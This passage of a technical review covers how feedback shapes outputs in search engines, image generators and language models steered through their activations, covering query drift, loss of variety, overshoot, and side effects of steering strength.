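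Most TREC topics come with a narrative, a short description of what assessors should count as relevant. When Llama's instructions included the narrative, its score on WT10G rose to 0.212, and feedback damaged far fewer queries. This suggests that the short query had been limiting the filter as much as the model's ability to read documents had. Ordinary searchers do not write narratives, however, so most search engines have less information than the filter had in this test.

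*A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (Jedidi and Lin, 2026) compared several kinds of feedback on 13 datasets, covering subjects from biomedicine to finance. The study used BM25, a standard engine that matches words, and two versions of Contriever, a vector-based neural engine. One version was further trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. The table gives average nDCG@20 scores under the Rocchio update. The score is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of an engine's first 20 results, and a perfect ranking scores 100.

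| Search engine | No feedback | Top 8 documents, unfiltered | Documents filtered by a language model | Passages written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.5 | 37.3 | 43.0 | 44.5 |
| Contriever | 30.4 | 28.5 | 35.6 | 37.1 |
| Contriever with MS MARCO training | 40.4 | 36.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |

Unfiltered feedback helped BM25 a little but made both neural engines worse. For the stronger neural engine, the score fell on 12 of the 13 datasets. The old finding that pseudo-relevance feedback helps on average therefore does not hold for every modern engine. With filtering, the same engine improved on nine datasets, stayed level on two and got worse on two. The filter asked a language model to grade the top ten documents from 0 to 3 and kept those that received the highest grade given. If every document gets 0, the filter keeps all ten even though none was graded relevant.

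The last column shows feedback from HyDE, a method in which a language model writes eight passages that might answer the query and the engine uses them as if they were relevant documents. These passages worked better than the filtered documents for all three engines. Much of the advantage came from having more examples, because the filter often accepted fewer than eight documents. When Jedidi and Lin gave both methods the same number of examples, the difference shrank to 0.8 points for BM25 and almost disappeared for the neural engines.

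Filtered documents can also work better than generated passages if the filter has better candidates to choose from. With BM25, filtering matched the generated passages when the model graded about 20 documents and beat them when it graded more than 40, although the engine still used at most eight. But the model has to read every candidate, so each search takes longer, especially if the documents are long. BM25's score also rose from 43.0 to 46.1 when it used documents found by Contriever, a stronger engine. Similarly, when systems at the 2003 workshop exchanged documents, they often benefited from one another's results.

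Zhu and colleagues moved the filtering into training. In their example, the query is about Omicron, the coronavirus variant. The first document usefully adds "COVID-19" to the query, but the second adds "Greek", which changes the subject. During training, their method revises each query several times with different numbers of documents and penalizes the model whenever more documents produce a worse revision. This should teach the model to take what is useful from extra documents and ignore the rest. The method did better than its base engines and earlier feedback methods on several tests with MS MARCO. It adds no separate filtering step to a search, but a developer has to train the model first.

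### Keeping weight on the original query

The standard anchored method for word-based engines is RM3. It treats the query and the feedback documents as two sets of word probabilities and mixes them:

new weight of a word = λ × (its probability in the query) + (1 − λ) × (its probability in the feedback)

Suppose the query is "copper mines", so each word has a probability of 0.5, and "Chile" has a probability of 0.2 in the feedback documents. With λ = 0.5, "Chile" gets a weight of 0.10 in the new query. With λ = 0.8, it gets 0.04. This anchor takes almost no computation, but its main drawback is that raising λ also reduces the weight of every useful word that the feedback contributes.

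Researchers have not settled on one value of λ. Singh and Croft found that 0.8 worked best for their method, while Jedidi and Lin set it to 0.5 for RM3. The right value should depend on how good the feedback is, and Jedidi and Lin's tests on neural engines support this. They compared a simple average of the query and the feedback documents with a Rocchio update that always gives the query 40% of the weight. With eight feedback documents, the simple average gives the query only 11%.

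For the stronger neural engine, the extra weight on the query raised the score from 32.8 to 36.7 with unfiltered feedback, but only from 41.9 to 42.5 with filtered feedback. Part of this difference may come from the filter accepting fewer documents, which also increases the query's share of the simple average. Still, the extra weight helped more when the examples were worse. Even with 40% of the weight on the query, though, unfiltered feedback left the engine 3.7 points below its score without any feedback.

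A fixed anchor has another problem when the user's aim changes. Levine, Roitman and Cohen (2017), in *An Extended Relevance Model for Session Search*, studied recorded sessions in which people typed several queries in a row and clicked on results. Their model keeps a running estimate of what the user wants and anchors each step's feedback to the query from that step. How much the feedback counts depends on how similar that query is to the latest one:

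weight of the feedback = λ × (similarity between that step's query and the latest query)

If λ is 0.8 and the two queries have a similarity of 0.5, the feedback gets 40% of the weight for that step and the query gets 60%. If the queries have no words in common, the feedback gets no weight. The user can therefore move the anchor by typing a new query, and old clicks from a different search lose influence.

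On 98 sessions from TREC 2012, the model scored 0.356 on nDCG@10, which covers the first ten results and here runs from 0 to 1. A plain search with the last query scored 0.249, and RM3 applied to the last query scored 0.311. On 87 sessions from 2013, the scores were 0.193, 0.113 and 0.134, in the same order. These gains reflect everything the model learns from a session, not only the moving anchor. They do show that a system can learn from several steps of feedback while following changes in what the user asks for, so anchoring does not have to hold users to their first query.

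### Merging results, constraining words and skipping feedback

The other remedies keep more of the feedback. In *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion*, Zighelnic and Kurland (2008) run both the original and the expanded query and merge the two lists of results. A document that ranks high in both lists stays near the top, while one that ranks high only in the expanded query's list moves down. The merged results were significantly better than the original query's and more robust than the expanded query's. However, the method has to combine a second set of results, and it lowers the rank of some good documents that only the expanded query could find.

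Collins-Thompson (2009), in *Reducing the Risk of Query Expansion via Robust Constrained Optimization*, instead treats the choice of added words as an optimisation problem that includes the risk of expansion as well as its benefit. His method can impose several constraints at once, and it allows for a range of values where its estimates are uncertain. For the query about recycling tires, a constraint might require the added words to cover both aspects, so that the engine could not add ten words about recycling and none about tires. RM3 reduces the weight of good and bad additions alike, whereas a constraint can exclude a risky combination and leave the other words at full weight. But someone has to choose the constraints, and the engine has to solve the optimisation problem for every query.

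Another option is to use feedback only on queries it will help. In the example of ten topics, skipping the three that feedback harmed would raise the average gain from 12% to 21%. In results from the 2003 workshop, some systems kept improving on average as they added more words. For these systems, the best number of added words for a single topic tended to be near 0 or near 100, which suggests that feedback often works best when used either heavily or hardly at all. Choosing the best number for every topic would have improved results by as much as 30%.

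It is hard to know in advance which queries to skip. The researchers could identify the best choice only because they had the relevance judgements. Harman and Buckley wrote in 2009 that, despite many efforts, no one knew how to choose a good approach for each topic. An engine can search with and without feedback and compare the results, but a large difference may mean that the query has drifted or that feedback has found what the original query missed.

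### Many rewritten queries at once

In a method called GenQR, a language model writes several alternative versions of a query, and the search engine uses them to find more documents. In *When More Reformulations Hurt*, V, Rathee and Anand (2026) tested GenQR with 3 to 50 versions on TREC topics from 2019. They measured recall, the share of all relevant documents that the system finds, within a limit of 100 documents. Recall was 0.488 with the original query alone and 0.510 with five versions. It fell as the number of versions grew further, and with 50 it was lower than with the original query.

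The study used a related rewriting method that involves no feedback from results, but a similar drift occurred. One query asked for the ingredients of Supartz injections, and a rewritten version asked what the ingredients were for. Documents that answer the second question are close to the subject but may be useless to the person who asked the first.

Their system, ReformIR, lets the language model write such versions and then learns which ones to trust:

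1. The engine searches with the original query and with every rewritten version, and puts all the results into one pool.
2. A simple formula predicts how relevant each document is, mainly from how well it matches each version of the query.
3. The system sends the most promising documents to a reranker, a slower model that reads a document together with a query and scores its relevance. The reranker always uses the original query.
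4. The system adjusts the formula to fit those scores, so a version that brings in poor documents loses influence. It then selects the next batch, until it has used up its limit of 50 or 100 documents.

On the 2021 topics, with a limit of 50 documents, recall was 0.242 for the original query and 0.224 for GenQR, so rewriting made the average search worse. Adding ReformIR raised recall to 0.299. In the Supartz example, ReformIR gave little weight to the rewritten version about the purpose of the ingredients, and recall rose from 0.26 to 0.36. On the 2019 topics, recall stayed high as the number of versions grew to 50. But the researchers had tuned the system on those topics, so the results from 2020 to 2022 are better evidence of how it would do on new queries.

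ReformIR took little more time than merging the results of all the versions equally, and it was 3.3 to 4.5 times as efficient as reranking with a language model of 7 billion parameters. Equal merging barely helped, with a recall of 0.226 on the 2021 topics. This is consistent with Zighelnic and Kurland's results, because they merged only two lists. The original query has half the influence when it supplies one of two lists, but about 2% when it supplies one of 51. Merging seems to limit drift only when the original query keeps a substantial share.

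The reranker is also an anchor, but it works differently from the weight in RM3. The rewritten queries can stray any distance from the original query because the system judges the documents they find against the original. A useful document can therefore enter the results even if it matches few of the user's own words. This protection depends on the quality of the reranker, MonoT5, which was trained on data from MS MARCO. All four of ReformIR's test sets also came from MS MARCO. In *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, reranking with MonoT5 gave the best results on MS MARCO but did worse than ordinary RM3 on two of the three other collections. ReformIR may therefore protect less well against drift on unfamiliar material.

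Filtering and anchoring have the clearest support since the change to language models. Filtering has become more effective because a model can judge meaning, and anchoring still limits the damage from poor examples. Merging still has support, but only in a narrower form. The newer experiments include no comparable test of the methods that constrain words or skip feedback.

The newer papers also report less about individual searches. V and colleagues report averages, as do Jedidi and Lin, and the study of language-model filtering reports a sharp fall in damaged queries without giving the number. None of them gives a figure comparable to the 1998 finding that feedback harmed about a third of queries, so a developer who adopts one of these remedies would still need to count the searches it makes worse.

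## Image generators steered by likes and dislikes

Image generators are convenient for studying how feedback affects newly made outputs, which tests on search collections can't show. People can judge a batch of pictures quickly, and researchers can measure how varied the batch is. But few experiments track variety from round to round, and most record only whether the images came closer to what the user wanted.

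### How FABRIC uses liked and disliked pictures

FABRIC, the 2023 system that guides generation with pictures the user has judged, is an early demonstration. It runs on Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, and relies on self-attention, the part of the model through which each region of an unfinished image draws on information from the other regions. Von Rütte and colleagues let the image draw on the feedback pictures as well. Each step of generation works as follows:

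1. The system adds noise to every feedback picture until it is as noisy as the unfinished image.
2. It runs these noisy pictures through the model and stores the features that the self-attention layers use.
3. It makes the conditional prediction, which follows the prompt, with the liked pictures' features available to self-attention.
4. It makes the unconditional prediction, which ignores the prompt, with the disliked pictures' features available instead.
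5. It combines the two with classifier-free guidance.

A separate weight sets how strongly the feedback pictures count. Feedback worked much better when the system applied it only in the first half of the steps. Von Rütte and colleagues suspect that the prompt largely determines the fine details, which form later.

### Better images, less variety

Both FABRIC experiments ran for three rounds, with four images per round. After each round, a program, not a person, marked one image as liked and one as disliked. As a control, the same kinds of model produced new images in every round without feedback. This was necessary because the best image so far tends to improve as the number of images grows, even without feedback.

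The first experiment used 1,000 prompts. The program marked the image with the highest Human Preference Score as liked and the one with the lowest as disliked. This score comes from a model trained on people's choices between images. Von Rütte and colleagues graded the results with PickScore, another model trained on such choices. From the second round on, the worst, average and best scores in a batch were all higher than without feedback. Both scores estimate what people in general prefer, so this is evidence that FABRIC can follow common taste, which is easier than following one person's.

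In the second experiment, each simulated user had a target, a picture that someone had posted on an art-sharing site along with its prompt. The program marked the image most similar to the target as liked and the least similar as disliked. Both the best and the worst images came closer to the target in rounds two and three, and the worst improved a lot. Likes and dislikes together worked better than likes alone. However, the experiment used CLIP similarity both to choose the feedback and to score the results, which probably inflated the scores.

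Variety collapsed in this experiment as soon as feedback began, and the images clustered around a single type close to the liked ones. Likes alone were enough to cause this. Von Rütte and colleagues think this probably happened because the model imitates the liked images, which serve as references. The mathematics of guidance also implies a loss of variety, because guidance exaggerates the contrast between two predictions, and this experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The feedback strength here was 0.8. Weaker feedback may narrow the images less, but the first experiment, which used 0.1, did not measure variety.

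To restore variety, the researchers tried prompt dropout, which deletes each word of the prompt with probability 0.3. After three rounds, the images were still more varied than those the full prompt had produced at the start, but they were worse overall and less similar to the target. Dropout can also delete essential words. If a prompt asks for a fox in snow, "fox" and "snow" both remain only 49% of the time. More varied images give the user more to choose from, so dropout might catch up over a longer session, but three rounds were too few to tell.

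### Why a model's own images rarely widen the choice

FABRIC was good at confining the model to the better part of its range but poor at extending that range, because users can only like what the model has already produced. Suppose 5% of the images for some prompt are watercolours, the rest are photographs, and the user wants a watercolour. A batch of four contains at least one watercolour about 19% of the time. In the other 81% of cases, the user can only like the best photograph, and the next batch moves closer to that photograph. Three independent batches would have a 46% chance of including a watercolour, and feedback on photographs could reduce that chance. For a rare kind of image, honest feedback may therefore work less well than generating more images without feedback.

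New material has to come from outside the feedback loop. Von Rütte and colleagues suggest starting with pictures from another collection, such as those the user liked in the past. Another option is to vary the prompts. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* describes an agent, trained in advance on people's choices, that offers users a diverse set of expanded prompts in each round.

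### Deliberate variation in APPO

*Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) presents APPO, a system that explores without such training. The user types a prompt, looks at nine images and selects those closest to the goal. APPO keeps the prompts that produced the selected images and has a language model write the rest of the next nine. The language model creates half of the new prompts by rewriting rejected prompts to resemble the selected ones, and the other half by recombining and altering the selected ones. If the rewritten prompts become too similar to the selected ones, the system makes bigger alterations.

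APPO also uses the user's opening prompt as an anchor. Before APPO generates any images, a language model compares each new prompt with it and restores any essential object that has gone missing. Li and colleagues want to prevent drift in which, for example, a cat on a chair ends up surrounded by ocean.

They tested the exploration with simulated users who preferred images similar to a target. The full system improved similarity by 19.6% over paraphrasing the opening prompt. With a fixed amount of exploration, the gain was 14.7%. Without the recombined prompts, the gain was 9.4% and progress stopped after six to eight rounds, which is indirect evidence that narrowing the variation offered to users does harm.

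In a study with 16 people, participants using APPO needed fewer than four rounds on average to get a satisfactory image. With PromptCharm, a tool for editing prompts by hand, they needed more than six. They reported less effort with APPO but felt less able to express themselves. Only 2 of the 32 APPO sessions failed to produce a satisfactory image within ten rounds. In one, the participant wanted Jörmungandr, a serpent from Norse mythology, but couldn't remember its name, and APPO never produced the right creature.

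In the other failed session, the participant found a promising image early on but also selected several others, hoping that APPO would combine their best parts. Those images also had unwanted features, and APPO never found the right combination. The selections were partly strategic, though not meant to deceive the system, because the participant made them to influence later images.

### Counting features in HRFD

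HRFD addresses this problem by inferring preferences one feature at a time. It divides 26 features, such as art style, layout and brightness, into three tiers and works on one tier at a time. In each round, a vision-language model labels the images only on the current tier's features. On a test set of 150 images, three separate runs all agreed with human experts on 97% of the labels. For features without a natural order, such as art style, Wang and colleagues then calculate an odds ratio for each possible value:

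odds ratio = (liked with the value × disliked without it) / (disliked with the value × liked without it)

A ratio above 1 means the user seems to like the value. Suppose four of the eight images in the first batch are watercolours. The user likes three of the watercolours and one other image, and dislikes one watercolour and three other images. The ratio would be (3 × 3)/(1 × 1) = 9, but HRFD starts every count at 1, so it is (4 × 4)/(2 × 2) = 4. The extra counts prevent division by zero and keep the system from reacting too strongly to a few ratings.

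The system then picks a style for each new image at random, with probabilities proportional to the odds ratios. The catalogue contains 15 art styles, and most have not appeared yet, so their ratios are still 1. The other 14 ratios add up to about 13, which gives watercolour a chance of 4 in 17, or roughly 23%. Even after the user shows a clear preference, most of the next batch would probably be in other styles. The system favours the preferred styles more strongly as it collects more feedback.

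HRFD also weights each round by how much information it can give about a value. The weight is 1 if half of the images have the value and 0 if all or none of them do. This prevents one version of the Chile problem seen in search. If all eight images show a wet street, liking some of them gives no information about wet streets, so the odds ratio doesn't change. A rule that averaged the liked images would add wet streets to the request. However, the weight doesn't help if the liked images happen to share an unwanted feature that the disliked ones lack.

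For ordered features such as brightness, HRFD measures how far each image's value is from the average of the liked images. A user who likes images with a brightness of 0.5 and dislikes those at 0.1 and 0.9 shows a clear preference, because the liked images are at a distance of 0 and the disliked ones at 0.4. HRFD then picks new values at random around the liked average. Some may be brighter than anything the user approved, but dislikes do not push the average outward as they can under guidance.

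The user's opening prompt remains a hard constraint throughout. HRFD is designed to narrow the options tier by tier, settling the overall style first, then composition and colour scheme, and then fine details. If the leading value of a feature stays the same for four rounds, the system locks it. Once it has locked a whole tier of features, they become hard constraints too, although the opening prompt takes priority if they conflict.

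### What the HRFD experiments found

The first version of the system, RFD, had no tiers. Wang and colleagues tested it on five kinds of subject, using a vision-language model as a simulated user to select the images closest to a target. The table shows averages across the five subjects after ten rounds.

| Version | Match with the target's features | Rounds until preferences settled |
|---|---|---|
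| Full system | 88% | 4.2 |
| All rounds weighted equally | 73% | 6.0 |
| Always uses the leading value | 66% | 6.2 |
| Uses only the latest round | 58% | 7.6 |
| Expanded prompt without feedback | 55% | Not applicable |

Always using the leading value made early mistakes hard to correct, which supports sampling values at random. Using only the latest round was hardly better than having no feedback. Remembering earlier rounds makes the system more accurate, but it also preserves old preferences, which is a problem for users who change their minds. For the versions with feedback, the match score assesses the preferences the system inferred, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the final pictures fit the prompt.

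Fifteen people tested the later version, HRFD, in sessions of up to 15 rounds with eight images per round. They needed significantly fewer rounds with HRFD than with APPO, reported less mental effort and frustration, and were more likely to consider the results worth the effort. The two systems did not differ significantly in physical demand or in how absorbed people felt.

The instructions may have helped HRFD in this comparison. Participants had to understand that it moves from coarse to fine features, and to select images for their overall fit rather than for one appealing detail. The second requirement discourages choosing images for a single detail, which led to one of APPO's failures. Participants also had to keep their preferences stable, so the comparison did not test what happens when preferences change.

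Removing the tiers hurt results the most, lowering the final images' CLIP similarity to 0.755, compared with 0.820 when the system used only the latest feedback and 0.833 when it weighted all rounds equally. Sessions without tiers lasted 14.6 rounds on average, close to the limit. Participants said they had to keep switching their attention between features to make sure each one reappeared. Wang and colleagues explain that selecting an image for one feature also reinforced the unwanted features that came with it. This is the closest evidence from image generators for the first prediction, that honest feedback can pull outputs toward things the user never wanted.

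### Damage from repeated editing

Research on repeated image editing measures fidelity round by round, although the user types instructions instead of clicking likes and dislikes. Each edit starts from the previous output, so small errors can accumulate. According to *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026), images change measurably even when the instruction is to reproduce them exactly. In *ACEdit*, Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) gave the editing model FLUX.2 Klein 15 instructions in a row, ten of which were to "keep the image as is". The picture gradually lost detail and its colours shifted strongly.

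In *MT Forcing* (2026), the visual quality score of the editor SenseNova-U1.5 fell from 4.09 to 3.03 over eight edits, and its pictures developed oversaturated lighting and exaggerated contrast. This resembles overshoot, although no dislikes had pushed the images in that direction. The problem is common among leading editors. In *MTEdit* (2026), a comparison using 5,000 cases, Seedream 5.0 Lite, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 scored between 3.51 and 3.83 after eight edits. A method designed to prevent the decline stayed between 4.27 and 4.30.

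An evaluator who judges each picture by itself can miss drift. In *Agent Banana* (2026), areas the user had not asked to change gradually took on the textures and style the generator tends to produce, even though each picture still looked realistic. A test of drift therefore has to compare each output with the original image or request, as well as with the previous output.

FABRIC may be vulnerable to this kind of damage because it feeds earlier images back into the model. APPO and HRFD pass on only words and generate each image from scratch, so visual errors should not accumulate in the same way.

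Dorfman and colleagues reduced the damage by training the editor with a second model that always works from the original image and the full list of instructions so far. The training changes the editor's weights, so it isn't in-session steering, but it gives a useful example of an anchor that follows the user's new instructions and isn't affected by errors in the intermediate pictures.

### Which predicted failures appeared

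Narrowing is the only predicted failure that these experiments on likes and dislikes measured directly, and they measured it only in FABRIC, with simulated users and strong feedback. The user studies of APPO and HRFD recorded rounds, workload and satisfaction, but not the variety within each batch. Both systems deliberately add variation, so FABRIC's collapse in variety is a poor guide to how much they narrow.

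The evidence on drift is indirect. In FABRIC's second experiment, the target pictures came from the same prompts that the system used. Over three rounds, the system's images became more similar to the targets on average, so severe drift, which would probably have made them less similar, was probably absent on average. An average can still hide failures on individual prompts, as it does in search. When researchers tested APPO and HRFD with parts removed, they did not remove APPO's check against the opening prompt or HRFD's hard constraint, so the effect of these anchors is unknown.

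None of the experiments with likes and dislikes tested for overshoot. FABRIC is the system most at risk, because disliked pictures enter the term that pushes the output away. Adding dislikes brought its images closer to the targets, so any overshoot was too small to cancel the benefit. HRFD's main experiments used a guidance scale of 1, at which the formula doesn't exaggerate anything, so guidance was unlikely to cause overshoot in them. HRFD labels the images' brightness in sessions that reach the last tier, so researchers could check for overshoot there by comparing the final images with the brightest ones the user liked in that tier.

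Prompt dropout, which weakens the prompt, is the closest thing to a test of anchoring. Contrary to the prediction, it made the images more varied, which suggests that a strong anchor can itself contribute to narrowing. But dropout increased variety before any feedback arrived, so we can learn little from it about whether an anchor slows the narrowing that feedback causes.

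## Language models steered through their activations

Researchers have measured the effects of activation steering on language models in far more detail than drift or overshoot in image generators. But they usually build the steering vectors from prepared examples, not from a user's feedback. UPSHIFT is one of the few systems that start from feedback.

### How UPSHIFT turns feedback into a vector

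UPSHIFT's vector is the average change in a model's activations between its first reply and a later reply that follows the user's feedback, such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". The average gives equal weight to each of the user's past conversations. Wang and colleagues tried both the reply after the first piece of feedback and the last reply in the conversation as the later reply. The last reply worked better in the main test, with activations averaged over the whole reply.

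Averaging across conversations keeps what recurs and tends to cancel what varies, such as factual corrections and changes of topic, but it also cancels opposite preferences. If someone asks for shorter answers about cooking as often as they ask for longer answers about tax, the average will contain little about length.

UPSHIFT learns across sessions. It computes the vector before the new question arrives and doesn't update it during the conversation. Tests of UPSHIFT can therefore show whether a vector made from feedback moves answers in the right direction, but not whether answers drift as feedback accumulates within one session.

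### Results with simulated users

Each of the 40 simulated users held 60 four-round conversations with each of two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The models then answered questions on ten new topics per user, with and without steering. A third language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the user's profile and judged pairs of answers without knowing how each was produced.

Wang and colleagues converted these judgements into Elo ratings. The best setting, at a strength of 0.05, raised the rating from 1364.0 to 1605.2 on Qwen3-8B and from 1341.9 to 1591.8 on Qwen3-32B. Under the usual Elo formula, the 241-point gain on Qwen3-8B corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

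They also used PrefEval, a benchmark in which a user reveals a preference and, after a long stretch of unrelated dialogue, a final question tests whether the model still follows it. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen3-8B scored 78.4% without steering, 83.6% at a strength of 0.05 and 83.4% at 0.07. When the model had to write an answer, the corresponding scores were 68.8%, 76.4% and 76.1%. The benefit had levelled off by 0.07, but the 0.2-point fall on the multiple-choice version is only about two questions in 1,000, too few to count as overshoot.

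The researchers used two controls to test where the Elo gain came from. In one, they compared adding the vector with subtracting it for all 40 users, and adding it won by up to 240 points on the smaller model and 282 on the larger. This makes it unlikely that the judge favored any change to the activations. It doesn't show that the vector is specific to each user, because a change nearly everyone requests, such as more specific detail, would also beat its opposite.

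To address that possibility, the researchers ran another control in which they substituted vectors from five other people for five users. The user's own vector did better in every setting, by 32 to 72 points on Qwen3-8B and 37 to 105 on Qwen3-32B. These gaps are much smaller than the gain over the unsteered model, so much of that gain may come from something most users' vectors share. With only five target users, the size of the gain specific to each user's own vector is uncertain.

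The LinkedIn profiles describe careers and backgrounds, not the kinds of answers people like. One model therefore had to guess from a profile what feedback the person would give, and a simulated judge had to guess from the same profile which answer the person would prefer. Their agreement shows that the vector can transfer such a guess to a new topic, but a real person with that profile might want something else. The judge's choices also can't show that steering preserved accuracy, because they measure preference and a person might prefer a wrong answer.

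### Combining several preferences

Most users have more than one preference. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built a separate vector for each of 36 writing traits on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tuned each vector on general questions, then tested the vectors on 125 summarisation and 100 email-writing tasks.

Even single traits varied widely in how easy they were to produce. On both models, bullet points and a formal tone were among the easiest, while rhyme and screenplay style were among the hardest. Many vectors also lost much of their effect when the task changed from answering general questions to writing summaries or emails. UPSHIFT's success on new topics doesn't show that it avoids this problem, because its test questions were conversation starters of the same kind as those it learned from.

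Subbiah and colleagues then steered for two traits at once, using several methods. In the table, scores run from 0 to 100, and the figures in brackets show the change from steering for one trait alone. The researchers consider outputs with coherence below 75 somewhat incoherent.

| Method | Qwen: trait expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
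| Remove the overlap between vectors, then add both | 46.8 (−28.5) | 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7) | 56.0 |
| Add each vector at a different layer | 49.9 (−26.6) | 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9) | 47.7 |
| Average the vectors at their tuned strengths | 45.4 (−29.9) | 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9) | 65.0 |
| Scale to equal length and average, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1) | 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7) | 94.5 |
| Scale to equal length and average, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1) | 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7) | 87.6 |

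Every method weakened the traits, but only some made the text incoherent. Averaging may explain why. If a system averages four vectors of equal length, each trait gets a quarter of its usual push and becomes much weaker. If the vectors are also perpendicular, the combined push is half as strong as a single vector's, so it disturbs the text less.

As the researchers added traits, coherence rose with the equal-length averages and fell further with the other methods. It therefore seems to depend more on the total strength of the steering than on the number of traits. By four traits, most methods produced no net expression of what the user wanted.

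UPSHIFT has the same trade-off within its single vector. If a user has four unrelated preferences and each appears in a quarter of past conversations, each gets a quarter of the weight. A developer can offset this by increasing the vector's strength, but that also increases the total disturbance to the model's activations.

### A separate strength for each kind of preference

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, describe an assistant that offers help without being asked, such as a reminder while the user is cooking. It stores a separate direction and strength for each of five categories of preference: timing, task priorities, autonomy, communication style and adaptation to context. The researchers first trained a small Llama model on simulated interactions. Its weights then stay fixed, and feedback changes only the stored directions and strengths.

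After each suggestion, the user can accept, reject or ignore it, rate each category from 1 to 5, and write a comment. A rejection, an ignored suggestion or a rating below 3 triggers an update. The system uses its own reply as a negative example and the user's comment as a positive one. It keeps a running average of the activations for each, and the difference between the averages becomes the direction for that category. Negative feedback also raises the category's strength, up to a fixed limit. If no recent feedback supports a category, its strength decays. When the assistant next responds, it adds up the contributions:

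new activation = old activation + sum over the five categories of (strength × direction)

The limit and the decay guard against the persistent correction in the earlier brightness example, but decay can also undo a correction that worked. Someone who complains about long replies and then says nothing more may be satisfied with the new length, and would have to complain again once the effect faded. The examples are also a problem, because a comment about a reply differs from the reply in many ways besides the preference, and the direction probably includes some of those differences.

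Any system that learns from choices will probably need a limit on how strongly it steers. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a user values attributes such as conciseness, then adjusts the probabilities of the next word instead of the activations. The score in its formula keeps increasing as the weights grow, so the method fixes their overall size and learns only their relative values from the user's choices. The designer has to set the strength with a separate parameter.

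In simulations, the benefit of steering was modest once the model had been trained. On kinds of activity absent from training, steering raised the share of correct timing decisions by 10 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall interaction quality did not change. Xuan and colleagues ran 500 interactions per simulated user and found no sustained decline in quality or clear drift toward too many or too few suggestions. This is evidence against runaway drift, but the system had a limit and decay, and the researchers did not track fluency.

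In the same study, the assistant's quality score depended heavily on which model simulated the users. It was 0.923 with GPT-4.1 and 0.619 with Claude Sonnet 4. UPSHIFT's comparisons between settings are more reliable than absolute scores because one judge rated all the settings, but another judge might still have ranked them differently.

Thirty-four people tried the assistant in ten illustrated scenarios. Those whose version adapted gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction than those with a fixed version. Only about 11 people used each version, so the differences could be due to chance.

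### What stronger steering does to the text

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model mathematically and then tested eleven real ones. Very weak steering adds little to the model's error in predicting ordinary text. While the steering strength is small, the added error grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the added error.

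At very large strengths, the output stops depending on the prompt. The steering formula adds a vector to the request's activation without reducing that activation, but the model rescales activations before using them, so a larger added vector shrinks the request's share of the total. If the two vectors are perpendicular and have the same length, the sum has a cosine of 0.71 with the original activation at a strength of 1, 0.32 at 3, and 0.10 at 10. The original activation is therefore a weaker anchor than it appears to be in the formula. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models toward joy at an extreme strength, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

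Prediction error is an imperfect measure of harm, since a user who wants an unusual style wants text that the model would otherwise be unlikely to produce. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured harm more directly by comparing 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using tests including fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety. Side effects generally grew as steering produced more of the target concept. Any activation method that produced more of the concept than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall.

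The gap was large for the simplest method, which adds the difference between two average activations, as UPSHIFT does. On the smaller model, it raised expression of the concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, while relevance to the question fell by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. The prompt raised expression by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. When the questions were in four languages other than English, the simplest method's benefit stayed the same, but its losses more than doubled. Some loss of relevance was inevitable because many of the concepts had little to do with the question, but that can't explain the loss of fluency.

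Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement, so the effect depended on the vector's direction, not only its size.

Steering can make a model's text much less fluent with little effect on its accuracy. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), amplifying a persona made Qwen2.5-7B incoherent but barely changed its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Steering away from a persona did less damage to the text. By contrast, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports sharp losses in accuracy on factual questions as steering suppressed the meaning of the content, while performance on formal logic often held up better.

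Steering doesn't always make text much less fluent. *VISPA* (2026), which steers models toward chosen values, reports reasonable fluency and only a small rise in perplexity, from 13.98 to 16.05. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower is usually better. But *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) warns that a model stuck repeating itself can also score well, because repetition is easy to predict.

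*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations instead of adding to them, and it largely preserved benchmark accuracy in all but one small model. However, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, found that rotation also had little of the intended effect. On a test of emotional expression with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 18.1, compared with 16.5 for no steering and 58.6 for an ordinary difference vector, so the preserved accuracy may reflect how little rotation changes the model.

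### Changes the user did not ask for

Steering a model towards one behaviour can change others even at moderate strengths. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) chose strengths at which the text remained sound, then measured how steering for one behaviour changed 66 others. On three models, steering for each behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points.

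One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Steering toward brevity tended to reduce explanation and initiative, and steering toward elaboration tended to increase both. A person who repeatedly asks for shorter answers could also get an assistant that volunteers less. Some of this happens because the answers have fewer words, but response length explained at most 19% of the measured effects.

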